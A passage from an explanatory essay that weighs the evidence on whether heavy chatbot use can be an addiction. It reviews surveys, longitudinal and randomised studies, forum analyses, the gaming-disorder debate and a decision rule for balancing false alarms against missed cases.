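Brand and colleagues' conditions are even harder to meet. To establish clinical relevance, they ask for several studies that include people seeking treatment. Vasiliu searched the literature up to January 2026 and describes the evidence as limited, mostly from surveys at one point in time, and without clinical correlates. He also found no evidence-based treatment for problematic chatbot use, so the public health benefit that Gullo and colleagues describe is still hypothetical.

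On theoretical fit, Vasiliu argues that an existing model of internet-use disorders could apply to chatbots. In this model, personal vulnerabilities, coping styles, emotional reactions and weak self-control combine to sustain addictive use. He finds all of these among chatbot users. But people with many other problems could show them too, and Brand and colleagues require theories of addiction to be the best explanation for the behaviour. Vasiliu also says that problematic use may be a poor way of coping with distress rather than an addiction in its own right.

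Researchers could test these explanations against each other. According to one leading theory of addiction, reminders of a drug trigger an increasingly strong urge to use it, even if the person enjoys it no more than before. If chatbot addiction works like this, a notification from a favourite character should trigger cravings in heavy users, including those whose lives are otherwise going well. If people mainly use chatbots to cope, their use should fall when they make friends or their depression lifts.

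The gap is even larger for evidence of shared mechanisms. Researchers on compulsive shopping have measured how much people sweat when they see shopping cues, and at least one group has scanned their brains. Researchers on pornography have studied cravings, attention and self-control in several kinds of experiment. For chatbots, Vasiliu describes a proposal that unpredictable answers, instant replies, notifications and flattery may stimulate the brain's dopamine system. This is a hypothesis drawn from a review of earlier literature, not a measurement of chatbot users.

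He also describes a study that recorded brain activity while people wrote essays and found weaker connectivity in those using ChatGPT. The difference may reflect mental effort, but people can put little effort into an essay without craving a chatbot or losing control of their use. The finding therefore shouldn't satisfy a critic who asks for biological evidence of addiction.

By late 2026, there is some evidence for each of the four things Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues asked for, but it comes from different people. In some surveys people report failed attempts to cut down, in others they report distress, and in a few cases there is impairment. A diagnosis requires all of these in the same person, along with evidence that chatbot use explains them.

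### Whether it is too early to ask for patients

Defenders of research on chatbot addiction can reply that these demands are unfair to a new field. People rarely seek treatment for a problem that has no name, and clinicians don't keep records under a diagnosis that doesn't exist. If researchers had to study patients before proposing a disorder, they might never find any. Vasiliu argues more mildly that unclear criteria are normal at this stage.

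Some of this evidence is also missing for better-known behavioural addictions. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* (2026), a review of research on gaming, eating, sex, buying, working and exercise, reports that the field still lacks rigorous studies that follow people over time to see whether their problems last and how impairing they are. It would be odd to expect more evidence from four years of chatbot research than from several decades of research on work or exercise.

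The reply justifies doing exploratory research but not calling the results a disorder, because the evidence is still missing even if there is a good reason for its absence. Weak research on other behaviours is a reason to be more careful about those behaviours too. The same review cites a five-year study in which excessive involvement was often temporary, so a survey taken at the wrong moment could class many people as addicted who would soon have recovered anyway.

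People can seek treatment before an official diagnosis exists. According to Flayelle and colleagues, the WHO added gaming disorder to ICD-11 partly because treatment providers were seeing more gamers who wanted help. Chatbot users could do the same. Vasiliu cites an estimate of more than 987 million users worldwide. If one in 10,000 had a serious problem, that would be nearly 100,000 people.

The lack of clinical studies doesn't show that nobody is addicted to chatbots. Many people with such an addiction would never see a doctor, and others would see one about depression or insomnia without mentioning a chatbot. Researchers could look for them in clinics that treat gaming disorder, depression or insomnia by asking new patients about chatbot use and interviewing those who report a problem. The interviewers would need to ask whether patients can control their use, whether they put it ahead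 of other things in their lives, and what harm it has done. They would also need to find out what other problems the patients have and when those began, and see the patients again a year later. We would learn more about whether chatbot addiction exists from even 50 such patients than from another questionnaire given to 1,000 students.

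## Finding out whether AI use causes the harm

Even if clinicians find patients who can't control their chatbot use and whose lives are badly disrupted, they still need to find out whether the chatbot use caused the disruption. For example, the man who loses sleep and work to nightly role-play may have become depressed because it kept him awake and away from his friends. He may have been depressed already and turned to the chatbot for comfort. Or a divorce may have made him depressed and also left him with nobody to talk to in the evenings.

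Any of these would produce a correlation between chatbot use and distress, so a correlation can't show which is right. In *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI*, medical students' scores for AI dependence correlated at 0.34 with anxiety and 0.32 with depression. We would see these numbers if AI dependence were making students ill, but also if anxious students were asking AI for reassurance. The difference matters for treatment, because taking the chatbot away should help the man if it caused his depression, but might make things worse if it is his main comfort.

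### What each design can rule out

| Design | Could distress have led to the use? | Could something else have caused both? |
|---|---|---|
| One survey | Yes | Yes |
| Use measured first, distress measured only later | Yes, if the distress was already there | Yes |
| Use and distress both measured every time | Much less likely | Yes, although three or more surveys help to remove lasting differences between people |
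| Random assignment to use or non-use | No | No, apart from chance differences between the groups |

Measuring use first and distress later doesn't establish which came first. For example, AI dependence and anxiety might correlate at 0.3 in January only because anxious students turn to AI. If anxiety is stable enough that its January and June levels correlate at 0.7, dependence in January will correlate at about 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 with anxiety in June, even though dependence has made nobody more anxious.

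To avoid this mistake, researchers have to measure anxiety in January as well and estimate

anxiety in June = *a* × anxiety in January + *b* × dependence in January + everything else.

In the example, *b* would be zero. If *b* is clearly above zero, dependent students became more anxious than other students who had started out equally anxious. That is better evidence of harm, but a divorce in the family could still have caused both the dependence and the growing anxiety. Random assignment deals with this problem too, because a coin toss doesn't depend on a student's anxiety or her parents' marriage.

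### Surveys that follow people over time

Researchers sometimes describe results from a single survey as predictions. Chen, Miao and Yang (2026), in *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors*, surveyed 1,258 Chinese students once and reported that social anxiety and using AI for escape or company were the main predictors of AI dependence. A predictor here is an answer that helps estimate another answer the same student gave in the same survey. The researchers' best model explained 17% of the variation among students whose data had not been used to fit it. They also say that tackling isolation is more effective than simply cutting down on AI use. That may be true, but it is a claim about what would happen if people changed, and testing it would require an experiment.

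Two studies by another team show what can go wrong when researchers don't measure distress at the start. Liu and colleagues found no significant direct link between students' AI dependence in January 2026 and their anxiety in June (standardised coefficient −0.030, 95% confidence interval −0.072 to 0.009). Two months earlier, the team had published a study with a similar design, *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* (Liu, Gu and Shi, 2026), which measured dependence in 865 students in November 2025 and psychological distress in May 2026. It found a clear positive link (0.284).

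Neither study measured anxiety or distress at the start, so neither can show that anyone's condition changed. In the January study, the simple correlation between dependence and later anxiety was slightly negative (−0.105), but the more dependent students may have been calmer all along, so this doesn't show that dependence protects them. The other study's positive correlation of 0.31 between dependence in November and distress in May may also reflect differences that already existed. If dependence and distress had correlated at 0.34 in November, as dependence and anxiety did among the medical students, and distress had been as stable as anxiety is in the example, the correlation with distress in May would have been about 0.24 even if dependence had no effect.

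Huang and colleagues measured dependence as well as anxiety and depression at the start. They used their two surveys of 3,843 Chinese adolescents to test whether each predicted the other, using a *cross-lagged panel model*, which combines the equation above with a second one for dependence. Adolescents with more anxiety and depression in the spring had higher dependence scores in the autumn than their spring dependence scores would suggest. Dependence in the spring did not predict later anxiety or depression. Using AI to escape problems and for company accounted for part of the link from distress to dependence, but using it for entertainment or to get things done did not.

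This is some of the better evidence that distress can lead to AI dependence. With so many participants, the researchers would probably have noticed if dependence also led to distress over those six months, unless the effect was very small. About 1,200 of the 5,057 adolescents did not take the second survey, but they had differed only slightly from the others in anxiety, depression and dependence, so their absence probably doesn't explain the result.

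A larger problem is that two surveys aren't enough to fully separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people. An adolescent with a difficult home may have been both more anxious and more drawn to AI for years, and the analysis can make it look as if one led to the other. With at least three surveys, researchers can compare each person's anxiety and AI use with their own usual levels. The result also may not apply to today's chatbots, since most of the data came from before ChatGPT.

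A later study surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. According to 404 Media, it found that people who used chatbots more were lonelier later, and that lonelier people later used chatbots more. Both effects were small and about the same size. This doesn't necessarily contradict Huang and colleagues, because the later study looked at loneliness and amount of use, not anxiety, depression and dependence. If both effects are real, they could reinforce each other, although the combined effect might still be small.

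Reviews can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) write in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* that studies more consistently link existing symptoms to greater AI use than they link AI use to later deterioration. But the longitudinal study of adolescents they cite for this is Huang and colleagues' study, so the review doesn't provide independent support. They acknowledge that most of the research comes from one-time surveys.

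*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a two-wave survey of people who used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower wellbeing, and the researchers attribute this to users spending less time with other people. That is plausible, but three of the six questions in their wellbeing score were about loneliness, social support and belonging. Someone who sees her friends less is likely to score worse on these even if she feels as cheerful as before, so the link between human contact and "wellbeing" comes partly from the choice of questions.

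### Purpose and frequency

Suh and colleagues recorded 114 American adults' motives for using AI in August 2024 and measured problematic use a year later to see whether the motives predicted it. Only seven people (6.1%) scored above the midpoint of the scale for problematic use, and nobody's average answer reached "somewhat agree". The study therefore mostly compares people who have no problem with people who may have a slight one.

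People with stronger motives for using AI in 2024 had higher scores for problematic use in 2025. Suh and colleagues estimated how much of this link was explained by using AI for emotional purposes and how much by using it often. The estimates were 0.32 for emotional purposes and 0.10 for frequency, in standardised units. A researcher looking for people at risk might therefore learn more by asking what they use a chatbot for than by measuring how often they use it.

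The study can't show that emotional use comes first, because the researchers measured purpose, frequency and problematic use in the same survey in 2025. Someone might discuss her feelings with a chatbot and then lose control of her use, or she might lose control first, feel bad about the work she is neglecting, and discuss that with the chatbot. The researchers also didn't measure problematic use in 2024, so some participants may have had the problem before the year began.

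The questions also overlap. One question about purpose was whether people used AI to manage their feelings, and one about problematic use was whether they turned to it to relieve helplessness or anxiety. A yes to the second is almost a yes to the first. When Suh and colleagues removed the question about helplessness and anxiety, emotional purposes still accounted for between 0.22 and 0.35, depending on the motive. The overlap therefore doesn't explain most of the result, but this check doesn't show whether the emotional use or the problematic use came first.

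In the same study, loneliness in 2025 correlated at 0.29 with problematic use in 2025, but loneliness in 2024 correlated with it at only 0.03. We would expect a stronger correlation with earlier loneliness if lonely people were the ones who went on to develop problems. With 114 people, though, the true correlation with earlier loneliness could be as high as about 0.2. The people who left the study had also been more likely to report a mental health condition (74%, compared with 47% of those who stayed), so some of the most vulnerable participants are missing.

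### What researchers assigned and what people chose

A randomised trial gives good evidence about the effects of what researchers assign at random, but participants still choose many other things themselves. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, for example, reports a four-week trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

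The differences between these groups are therefore evidence of cause and effect. People with a voice chatbot initially seemed less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people with a text chatbot. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot.

The trial is better known for finding that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less with other people, and had higher scores for emotional dependence and problematic use. But participants chose how long to talk, so this is only a correlation. A lonely month may have led someone to talk to the chatbot more. The advantages of voice also shrank among heavy users, which is harder to interpret because the researchers assigned participants to use voice but didn't assign how much they used it.

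Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Researchers need a comparison group that does something other than use a chatbot.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. This is evidence against a large effect, but a trial of this size that compared the two groups once would miss an effect of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time.

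Participants who wanted social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. But the researchers did not assign anyone to see the chatbot as human, so this result is a correlation, even though the trial was randomised.

Li, Folk and colleagues compared a supportive chatbot with a human being in a preregistered trial, meaning that they had published their plan in advance (abstract in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*). According to Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, people who texted a randomly chosen peer every day became less lonely over time, while people who chatted with the chatbot did not. Failing to help is different from doing harm, but the chatbot could still leave someone worse off if she talks to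 it instead of making friends.

A chatbot built to improve wellbeing may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which students who used such a tool had more positive feelings after six weeks than students who didn't (by 0.33 standard deviations). Loneliness fell in both groups, probably because students make friends as the semester goes on, but it fell faster among students with the tool. Without the comparison group, the tool would have seemed to cause all of the improvement. The trial is good evidence that this tool helps a little, but it is little evidence about ordinary chatbots, which aren't designed to improve wellbeing.

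Researchers have also asked people to use AI for emotional support to see whether they become dependent on it. Suh and colleagues recruited their 114 participants from an experiment run in the summer of 2024. In that experiment, 89 people had to use an AI assistant for at least 10 minutes a day for five weeks, for purposes such as talking through personal struggles or managing stress. Another 60 people carried on as usual. The first group became more attached to AI, but neither group reported more dependence on it.

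A year later, Suh and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in problematic use, which averaged 1.68 out of 5 among people told to use AI for emotional support and 1.52 among the others. But only 114 people remained, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a slight reduction to an increase of about 0.6 standard deviations. The people told to use AI were lonelier (6.4 compared with 5.6 on a scale from 3 to 9), but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for comparing the groups on eight outcomes. A larger trial should test the difference in loneliness again.

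These trials are more useful for understanding ordinary users than people like the man with the nightly role-play. Ten minutes a day for five weeks is a small dose, and someone who stops when the experiment ends has shown that he can stop. No ethics committee would let researchers assign people to talk to a chatbot until three in the morning every night for a year, but researchers can ask people who already use chatbots to stop.

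### Taking the chatbot away

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an abstinence trial in which researchers assigned one group of AI users to give up AI for 14 days and a control group to give it up for one day. Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group (coefficient −0.099, *p* = 0.028). Daily reports also showed a growing difference in social behaviour between the groups, with the 14-day group socialising more, according to the paper's title.

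Giving the control group one day of abstinence was sensible, because both groups then consisted of people who had signed up to go without AI. The result suggests that ordinary AI use makes people slightly lonelier, perhaps by taking up time they would otherwise spend with others. It is the most direct evidence so far that current use does some harm, but it is not very strong. Participants knew whether they had given up AI, and those who expected to feel better may have reported that they did. The researchers also tested loneliness and emotional state as separate hypotheses without adjusting for having two chances of a positive result. A simple adjustment would double the *p*-value to 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

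This result does not necessarily conflict with Guingrich and Graziano's, because the two trials tested different things. Guingrich and Graziano gave people a companion to talk to and compared it with word games, while the abstinence trial took away the AI that people had already chosen to use. A habit built over months may displace more of a person's social life than a daily task for an experiment does. People who give up a chatbot may also be more likely to phone a friend instead than people who give up word games.

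Researchers can also use abstinence to test for dependence by looking for withdrawal. Symptoms of drug withdrawal typically appear soon after a person stops, fade over days or weeks, and go away quickly if the person takes the drug again. Researchers could look for the same pattern in people who stop using chatbots by asking them every day about irritability, low mood, sleep and cravings. The contented programmer would be annoyed without AI too, but her annoyance should come only when she has code to write, and it shouldn't fade after two weeks if her work is still slower.

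The abstinence trial collected daily reports, which a test of withdrawal needs. But its main outcomes were emotional state, wellbeing and loneliness, so it mainly tested whether people's lives improve without AI. Its control group is also less suitable for studying withdrawal, because both groups gave up AI for at least a day. Any symptoms in the first 24 hours could appear in both groups and cancel out in the comparison. A trial of withdrawal should have a group that keeps using AI throughout.

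A study that asks people to stop using a chatbot for two weeks should also count those who fail to stop. Anyone who expects to find this unbearable is unlikely to volunteer, and those who do volunteer may drop out or secretly keep using the chatbot. If researchers analyse only the people who lasted the full two weeks, they will conclude that stopping is easy. They should check the chatbot's records, report how many people went back to it, and ask them why.

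Even clear withdrawal would not establish addiction, because a patient who takes pain medicine as prescribed can have withdrawal symptoms without being addicted. Researchers would still have to show impaired control and serious harm.

### Letting people limit themselves

Economists have a way to measure the first of these without asking people whether they feel addicted. In "Digital Addiction" (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American adults. An app on each person's phone recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The experiment had two main parts:

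- **Paying people to cut down.** For three weeks, some participants could earn $50 for each hour by which they reduced their average daily use. They cut it by about 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used these apps about 19 minutes a day less than the control group. This suggests that the apps are habit-forming, since using them less for a while made people want them less afterwards.
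- **Letting people set limits.** Other participants could set a daily limit for each app, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to do so. They reduced their use by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

The second result is evidence of a self-control problem. Someone who always uses her phone exactly as much as she wants has no reason to restrict her use tomorrow. People who set limits that stop them expect that tomorrow they will want to use their phones more than they now think is good for them. The limits also show what people do about this, which a questionnaire can't show.

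The economists then used a mathematical model to estimate that people would use these apps 31% less if they had no self-control problems. This is larger than the 16% reduction from limits, partly because the economists assumed that using the apps less now weakens the habit and so reduces use later.

The 31% is a share of use, not of people, so it doesn't mean that nearly a third of users are addicted. Many people would like to spend half an hour less on their phones and aren't much harmed by failing to. The method measures something closer to overuse by the person's own standard.

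The method would tell apart two chatbot users whom a count of hours can't distinguish. If researchers let the contented programmer limit her use for the next day, she would probably set no limit, or one she would never reach. The man who role-plays every night might spend two hours a day with his chatbot but set a limit of 30 minutes. Three-quarters of his use would then count as unwanted, compared with none of hers.

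The limits can also miss people who have a problem. Someone who doesn't realise he has one won't set a limit, and someone who is ashamed of it may not join the study. A person who sets a limit and keeps to it has a self-control problem that he can manage with a little help, which is different from an addiction. The most worrying participants would be those who override their limit every night and set it again the next day. Researchers should therefore let people override their limits, with a small inconvenience, and record how often they do.

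The chatbot trials described above assigned people to use AI or go without it and did not let them choose their own limits, so they don't measure how much chatbot use people would rather avoid. It would be wrong to use the 31% from social media instead. Much chatbot use is for work or study, which people may not want to reduce, and even for companionship the figure could be higher or lower.

In a version for chatbots, a limit would have to cover all of them, because people can easily switch from one to another (Suh and colleagues asked about 13 platforms). Participants should be able to limit only some of their use, such as role-play or anything after midnight, because a limit on total time would also stop them working. Payments for cutting down should also target specific uses, since otherwise the easiest way for the programmer to earn $50 would be to do less work.

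Such a trial could also test whether chatbot use causes harm. If the researchers offered the limits to a random half of the participants, they could compare the two halves' sleep, work and mood a few months later. Suppose the people offered limits spent 30 minutes less on late-night role-play and slept 20 minutes longer than the others. Because chance decided who got the limits, neither earlier depression nor a divorce could explain the difference.

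## Weighing false alarms against missed cases

Teachers, doctors and lawmakers usually have to decide what to do about heavy use before anyone knows whether it is doing harm. They can make two mistakes. One is a *false alarm*, which means treating someone as having a problem they don't have, as when a doctor tells the contented programmer that she is addicted to AI. The other is a *missed case*, which means overlooking a real problem, as when a doctor tells the man with the nightly role-play that everyone uses chatbots these days. Reducing one mistake tends to increase the other, so the right balance depends on how much harm each does.

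### What a false alarm costs

Research on Instagram provides some of the best evidence that the word "addiction" can do harm. In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025), Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood asked 380 American adults how addicted to Instagram they felt and assessed their symptoms. According to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted and 5% substantially agreed, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. At least eight in nine of those who felt addicted were therefore not at risk by the researchers' standard.

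The 2% amounts to about eight people, so the true share among similar users could plausibly be between 1% and 4%. The figure also depends on a cut-off, and a more lenient one would have narrowed the gap. People who felt addicted reported more failed attempts to cut back than others did, according to Nautilus' *You're Probably Not Addicted to Social Media* (2025), so some of them may have had a milder problem. Others may have used the word loosely, as people do when they say they are addicted to a television series. The survey is good evidence that feeling addicted is a poor guide to having the symptoms, but saying that people "overestimate" their addiction assumes that the questionnaire is right.

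Anderson and Wood suspect that the news media are partly responsible for people feeling addicted to social media. They searched American news articles from November 2021 to November 2024 and found 4,383 that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". Nautilus reports that lawsuits and a May 2023 warning from the US Surgeon General prompted much of this coverage. The count shows that journalists use the first phrase far more than the second, but they can describe a habit in other ways, such as "too much scrolling". It also doesn't show that reading the articles made anyone feel addicted.

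To test whether the label itself has an effect, the researchers ran an experiment with another 824 Instagram users. A randomly chosen group first read that their use might be addictive, in language taken from the Surgeon General's warning, and thought about whether this applied to them. Both groups then rated how much control they had and whom they blamed for their overuse. People who had read about addiction felt less in control, blamed both themselves and Instagram more, and had a stronger wish to cut down.

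Since chance decided who read the introduction, the introduction very probably caused the different answers. But people who have just read that an app may be addictive can guess what the researchers expect them to say. We also don't know whether the feeling lasted until the evening or changed how anyone used Instagram. A stronger wish to cut down might even help people who do overuse it. Anderson and Wood worry that people who believe they are addicted will doubt they can stop, and so won't try simple measures such as turning off notifications. This is plausible, but only a longer experiment could confirm it.

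The results may not apply to teenagers either, because both samples were adults and the average age in the survey was 44. Natalia Martín-María, a psychologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025), considers this the study's most important limitation. She would like the study repeated with people aged 12 to 30.

Talk of addiction may also affect scores on the questionnaires that measure it. Lehenbauer-Baum, Klaps and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond time spent online*, gave the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale to 291 adults and asked whether warnings about social media made them question their own use. Those who took such warnings personally had higher addiction scores (a standardised coefficient of 0.27), even after the researchers allowed for hours of use and reasons for use. Weekly hours were no longer significantly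 linked to the scores in this analysis.

Warnings may lead people to report ordinary use as a symptom, or people with a real problem may be right to think the warnings apply to them. We can't tell which from a single survey. If the first explanation is even partly true, alarming headlines about addiction could raise the addiction rate measured in the next survey.

### What a missed case costs

Even a rate of 2% can mean a lot of people. Ahene, in *Most Instagram Users Overestimate Their Addiction to Social Media, Study Finds*, applies it to 121.4 million American users, which gives about 2.4 million people who may be at risk. (Anderson and Wood think that talk of addiction may have inflated this figure too.)

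Esther Rincón, who also commented for Science Media Centre Spain, describes very serious cases, including children and adolescents who are failing at school and in conflict with their families. But she says patients rarely come in because they think they are addicted to Instagram. They usually come about something else, such as anxiety or depression, and the problem with social media emerges later. A clinic that waited for patients to name the problem would miss many of them.

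For chatbots, the most detailed accounts come from what users write online. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 posts and comments from Reddit forums in which people described their own use as addictive. This is the forum study mentioned earlier, which distinguished three types of chatbot addiction:

- **Escapist roleplay** (125 entries). The user becomes immersed in fictional worlds created with the chatbot and often prefers them to real life.
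- **Pseudosocial companionship** (86). The user becomes attached to a chatbot as if it were a friend or partner.
- **Epistemic rabbit hole** (13). The user compulsively asks question after question, to the point of neglecting other things.

The remaining 110 entries did not clearly fit a type. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 109 described chatbots dominating the person's thoughts and behaviour, 63 described conflict with other parts of life, and 45 described failed attempts to cut down. The first can be a sign of enthusiasm, but the other two are more worrying. One user kept deleting and re-downloading the app, and felt chest pain when doing anything else.

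The evidence that each type needs different help comes from very few entries. Spending time with real people helped all four companionship users who reported trying it, but none of the three role-players. Hobbies and other creative outlets, such as writing stories without AI, seemed to work better for role-players.

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 318 posts from a forum about Character.AI, by users whose posts suggested they were 13 to 17. The researchers use "overreliance" to mean what others call digital addiction, and they did not test whether teenagers accepted wrong answers. In 60 posts, teenagers were frustrated with their own use, often because they couldn't stop. In 40, they put the app before everything else, including schoolwork, friends and looking after themselves,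 and in 24, they had lost relationships or become more isolated. One teenager had skipped classes to use the app, and another had 89 hours of screen time in a week.

If even some of these accounts are accurate, dismissing all concern about chatbots as panic would leave some teenagers without help. A 15-year-old whose case is missed could lose a year of school and most of her friends, and may find it hard to catch up.

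### What people's own posts can show

Posts like these are good evidence that serious cases exist. One true account is enough to show that, and hundreds of people are unlikely to have invented such similar problems. The teenagers' posts came from 291 accounts, 92% of which contributed only one post, so a few prolific writers can't have produced the pattern.

We can't tell from the posts how common such cases are. Dividing 291 by the forum's more than 2.5 million members wouldn't give a meaningful rate, because the 291 leave out teenagers who had a problem but never posted about it or never revealed their age, and the 2.5 million include adults and people who no longer use the app.

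The percentages within the sample are also poor estimates of prevalence. The 60 frustrated posts make up 19% of the total, but Namvarpour and colleagues had searched for words such as "addict", "unhealthy" and "quit", so the figure doesn't show that 19% of teenagers on Character.AI can't stop.

Shen and colleagues think their results provide evidence that chatbot addiction is a distinct phenomenon. The posts they studied are good evidence that some people are being harmed, which critics had doubted, but much weaker evidence that the harm comes from addiction. This is because the researchers kept only posts in which people described themselves as addicted, and then used Griffiths's six components of addiction to help interpret their symptoms. Some of those people may have picked up the word "addicted" from the news, as Anderson and Wood suspect Instagram users do.

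The study of teenagers used the same components, but sometimes applied them too broadly. For example, it counted 22 posts by people upset about changes to the app as signs of withdrawal. Some of these teenagers were grieving for a character they loved, but others may just have been annoyed by the changes. In another 18 posts, teenagers said they used the app less after they made friends, found a partner or had other priorities. We would expect this if they had been using it to cope with loneliness, although those with the worst problems may also find it hardest to make friends.

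### The dispute over gaming disorder

Researchers had a similar argument about video games. In November 2016, 26 scholars wrote to the WHO asking it to remove gaming disorder from the draft of ICD-11. They published the letter as *Scholars' open debate paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder* (Aarseth, Bean and colleagues, 2017). Ten commentaries followed, most in favour of the diagnosis. A larger group of critics replied in *A weak scientific basis for gaming disorder* (Van Rooij, Ferguson and colleagues, 2018), and supporters answered the same year in *Including gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Rumpf, Achab and colleagues, 2018). Both sides accepted that some gamers have serious problems, but they disagreed on five main points.

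The critics said the evidence was not good enough, because studies of patients were scarce and small and joke answers had inflated survey estimates. Rumpf and colleagues replied that the decision rested on clinical evidence and public health needs, as it does for any other disorder. Some supporters admitted that the research had gaps but expected a diagnosis to attract better studies. Van Rooij and colleagues pointed out that people had hoped for the same thing in 2013, when DSM-5 listed Internet gaming disorder for further study, but that researchers had mostly tested the proposed criteria instead of studying patients.

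The critics' doubts have held up fairly well. A recent review, *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use*, reports that researchers still use different definitions and that most of the evidence comes from surveys taken at one point in time. But we don't know whether research would have been better without a diagnosis.

Aarseth and colleagues objected to criteria such as thinking about games a lot, playing to improve one's mood and lying about time spent playing, because many people without a problem meet them. Later critics cited estimates that between 1.1% and 10.9% of gamers are highly engaged players who look like problem gamers but are not significantly impaired. The objection is strong against counting DSM-5 symptoms but weaker against the final ICD-11 diagnosis, which the schoolboy with five DSM-5 symptoms would not have received.

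The critics thought that many patients might be playing to cope with depression or another disorder. They suggested treating that disorder first and seeing whether the gaming problem went away. If it didn't, the patient would need help with the gaming itself, however it began.

In *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder*, Vladimir Poznyak of the WHO says a diagnosis of gaming disorder will help patients get appropriate treatment. Fachverband Medienabhängigkeit, a German media addiction association, also saw a clinical and public health need for the diagnosis. Critics of the diagnosis replied that people see family therapists without having a "family disorder", and that bereaved people can get help without a diagnosis. That answer holds where anyone can use such services, but not for a patient whose insurer pays only for recognised disorders. The critics accepted that insurance coverage was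 a benefit of the diagnosis, but thought the risks outweighed it.

Critics of a gaming disorder diagnosis expected it to stigmatise millions of healthy children and cause more conflict with their parents. Some supporters replied that the diagnosis would apply only to patients. Van Rooij and colleagues thought this was optimistic, given how the media exaggerate the harms of gaming. An experiment by Anderson and Wood later gave their view some support, since a short text about addiction changed how ordinary Instagram users described themselves.

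The most disturbing harm the critics mentioned was the use of military-style "gaming-addiction camps", where children had reportedly suffered physical and psychological abuse. These camps existed before the WHO adopted the diagnosis, so rejecting it would not have been enough to prevent them, but an official diagnosis could make them look more respectable.

The two sides may have weighed false alarms and missed cases differently partly because of their work. According to *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, most psychiatrists and clinical psychologists supported the diagnosis, while its opponents came mainly from media psychology. Clinicians see people whose problems have become serious, while researchers who survey gamers mostly encounter healthy ones. The critics asked the WHO to "err on the side of caution" by waiting, but the parents of a boy who has stopped going to school because of gaming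 might think it more cautious to treat him now.

### A rule for when to act

A simple rule from decision theory makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose there is a chance *p* that someone has a problem, a false alarm costs *F*, and a missed case costs *M*. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × *F* on average, because it does harm only if the person is healthy. Doing nothing costs *p* × *M*. Acting is therefore better when

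*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. At that threshold, we would accept up to four false alarms for each real case. Only the ratio matters, so we don't have to estimate how bad either error is on its own.

The threshold depends on the response we plan. A free leaflet takes a healthy reader a minute and perhaps causes a little worry, while a mistaken diagnosis may mean months of unnecessary treatment and a label on someone's medical record. The harm from a missed case is whatever the response would have prevented, which is less for a leaflet than for treatment. The table uses invented values for false alarms and missed cases under three responses.

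| Response | Cost if the person is healthy | Harm prevented if they are addicted | Act when the chance of addiction exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free leaflet | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Clinical interview | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Diagnosis and treatment | 150 | 100 | 60% |

In the earlier example of 10,000 chatbot users, 2% were addicted, which is too few to justify sending everyone even a leaflet. Among the 1,630 people the questionnaire flagged, about 10% were addicted, which is enough to justify leaflets but not interviews. Sending leaflets to everyone flagged would leave the 1,470 healthy people 1,470 units worse off in total and the 160 addicted people 3,040 units better off. Diagnosing and treating everyone flagged would leave the healthy people 220,500 units worse off and the addicted people 16,000 units better off.

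Suppose researchers then ask the flagged people whether they have lost a job or a place on a course because of their chatbot use, and half of the addicted people say yes, but only 5% of the healthy ones do. Of the roughly 154 people who say yes, 80 are addicted, or 52%. That is well above the threshold for an interview but below the threshold for a diagnosis. The interview can then provide the evidence needed for a diagnosis.

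A leaflet's wording can also change its threshold. If the title "Are you addicted to AI?" made healthy readers feel less in control, as the introduction did in the Instagram experiment, the harm from a false alarm might be 5 units instead of 1. The threshold would rise to 21%, and sending the leaflet to everyone flagged would do more harm than good. A leaflet called "How to spend less time with chatbots" could give the same advice with less harm.

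The rule can't supply the numbers needed to apply it. Nobody has measured the chance that a heavy chatbot user is addicted, and people will disagree about how much harm each kind of mistake does. The harm also falls on different people. A school that ignores a struggling pupil saves itself trouble, while the pupil and her family suffer the consequences. But people can use the rule to see whether they disagree about the chance that someone has a problem or about how bad a mistake would be. More research could settle the first disagreement but not all of the second.

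### What the word does in court

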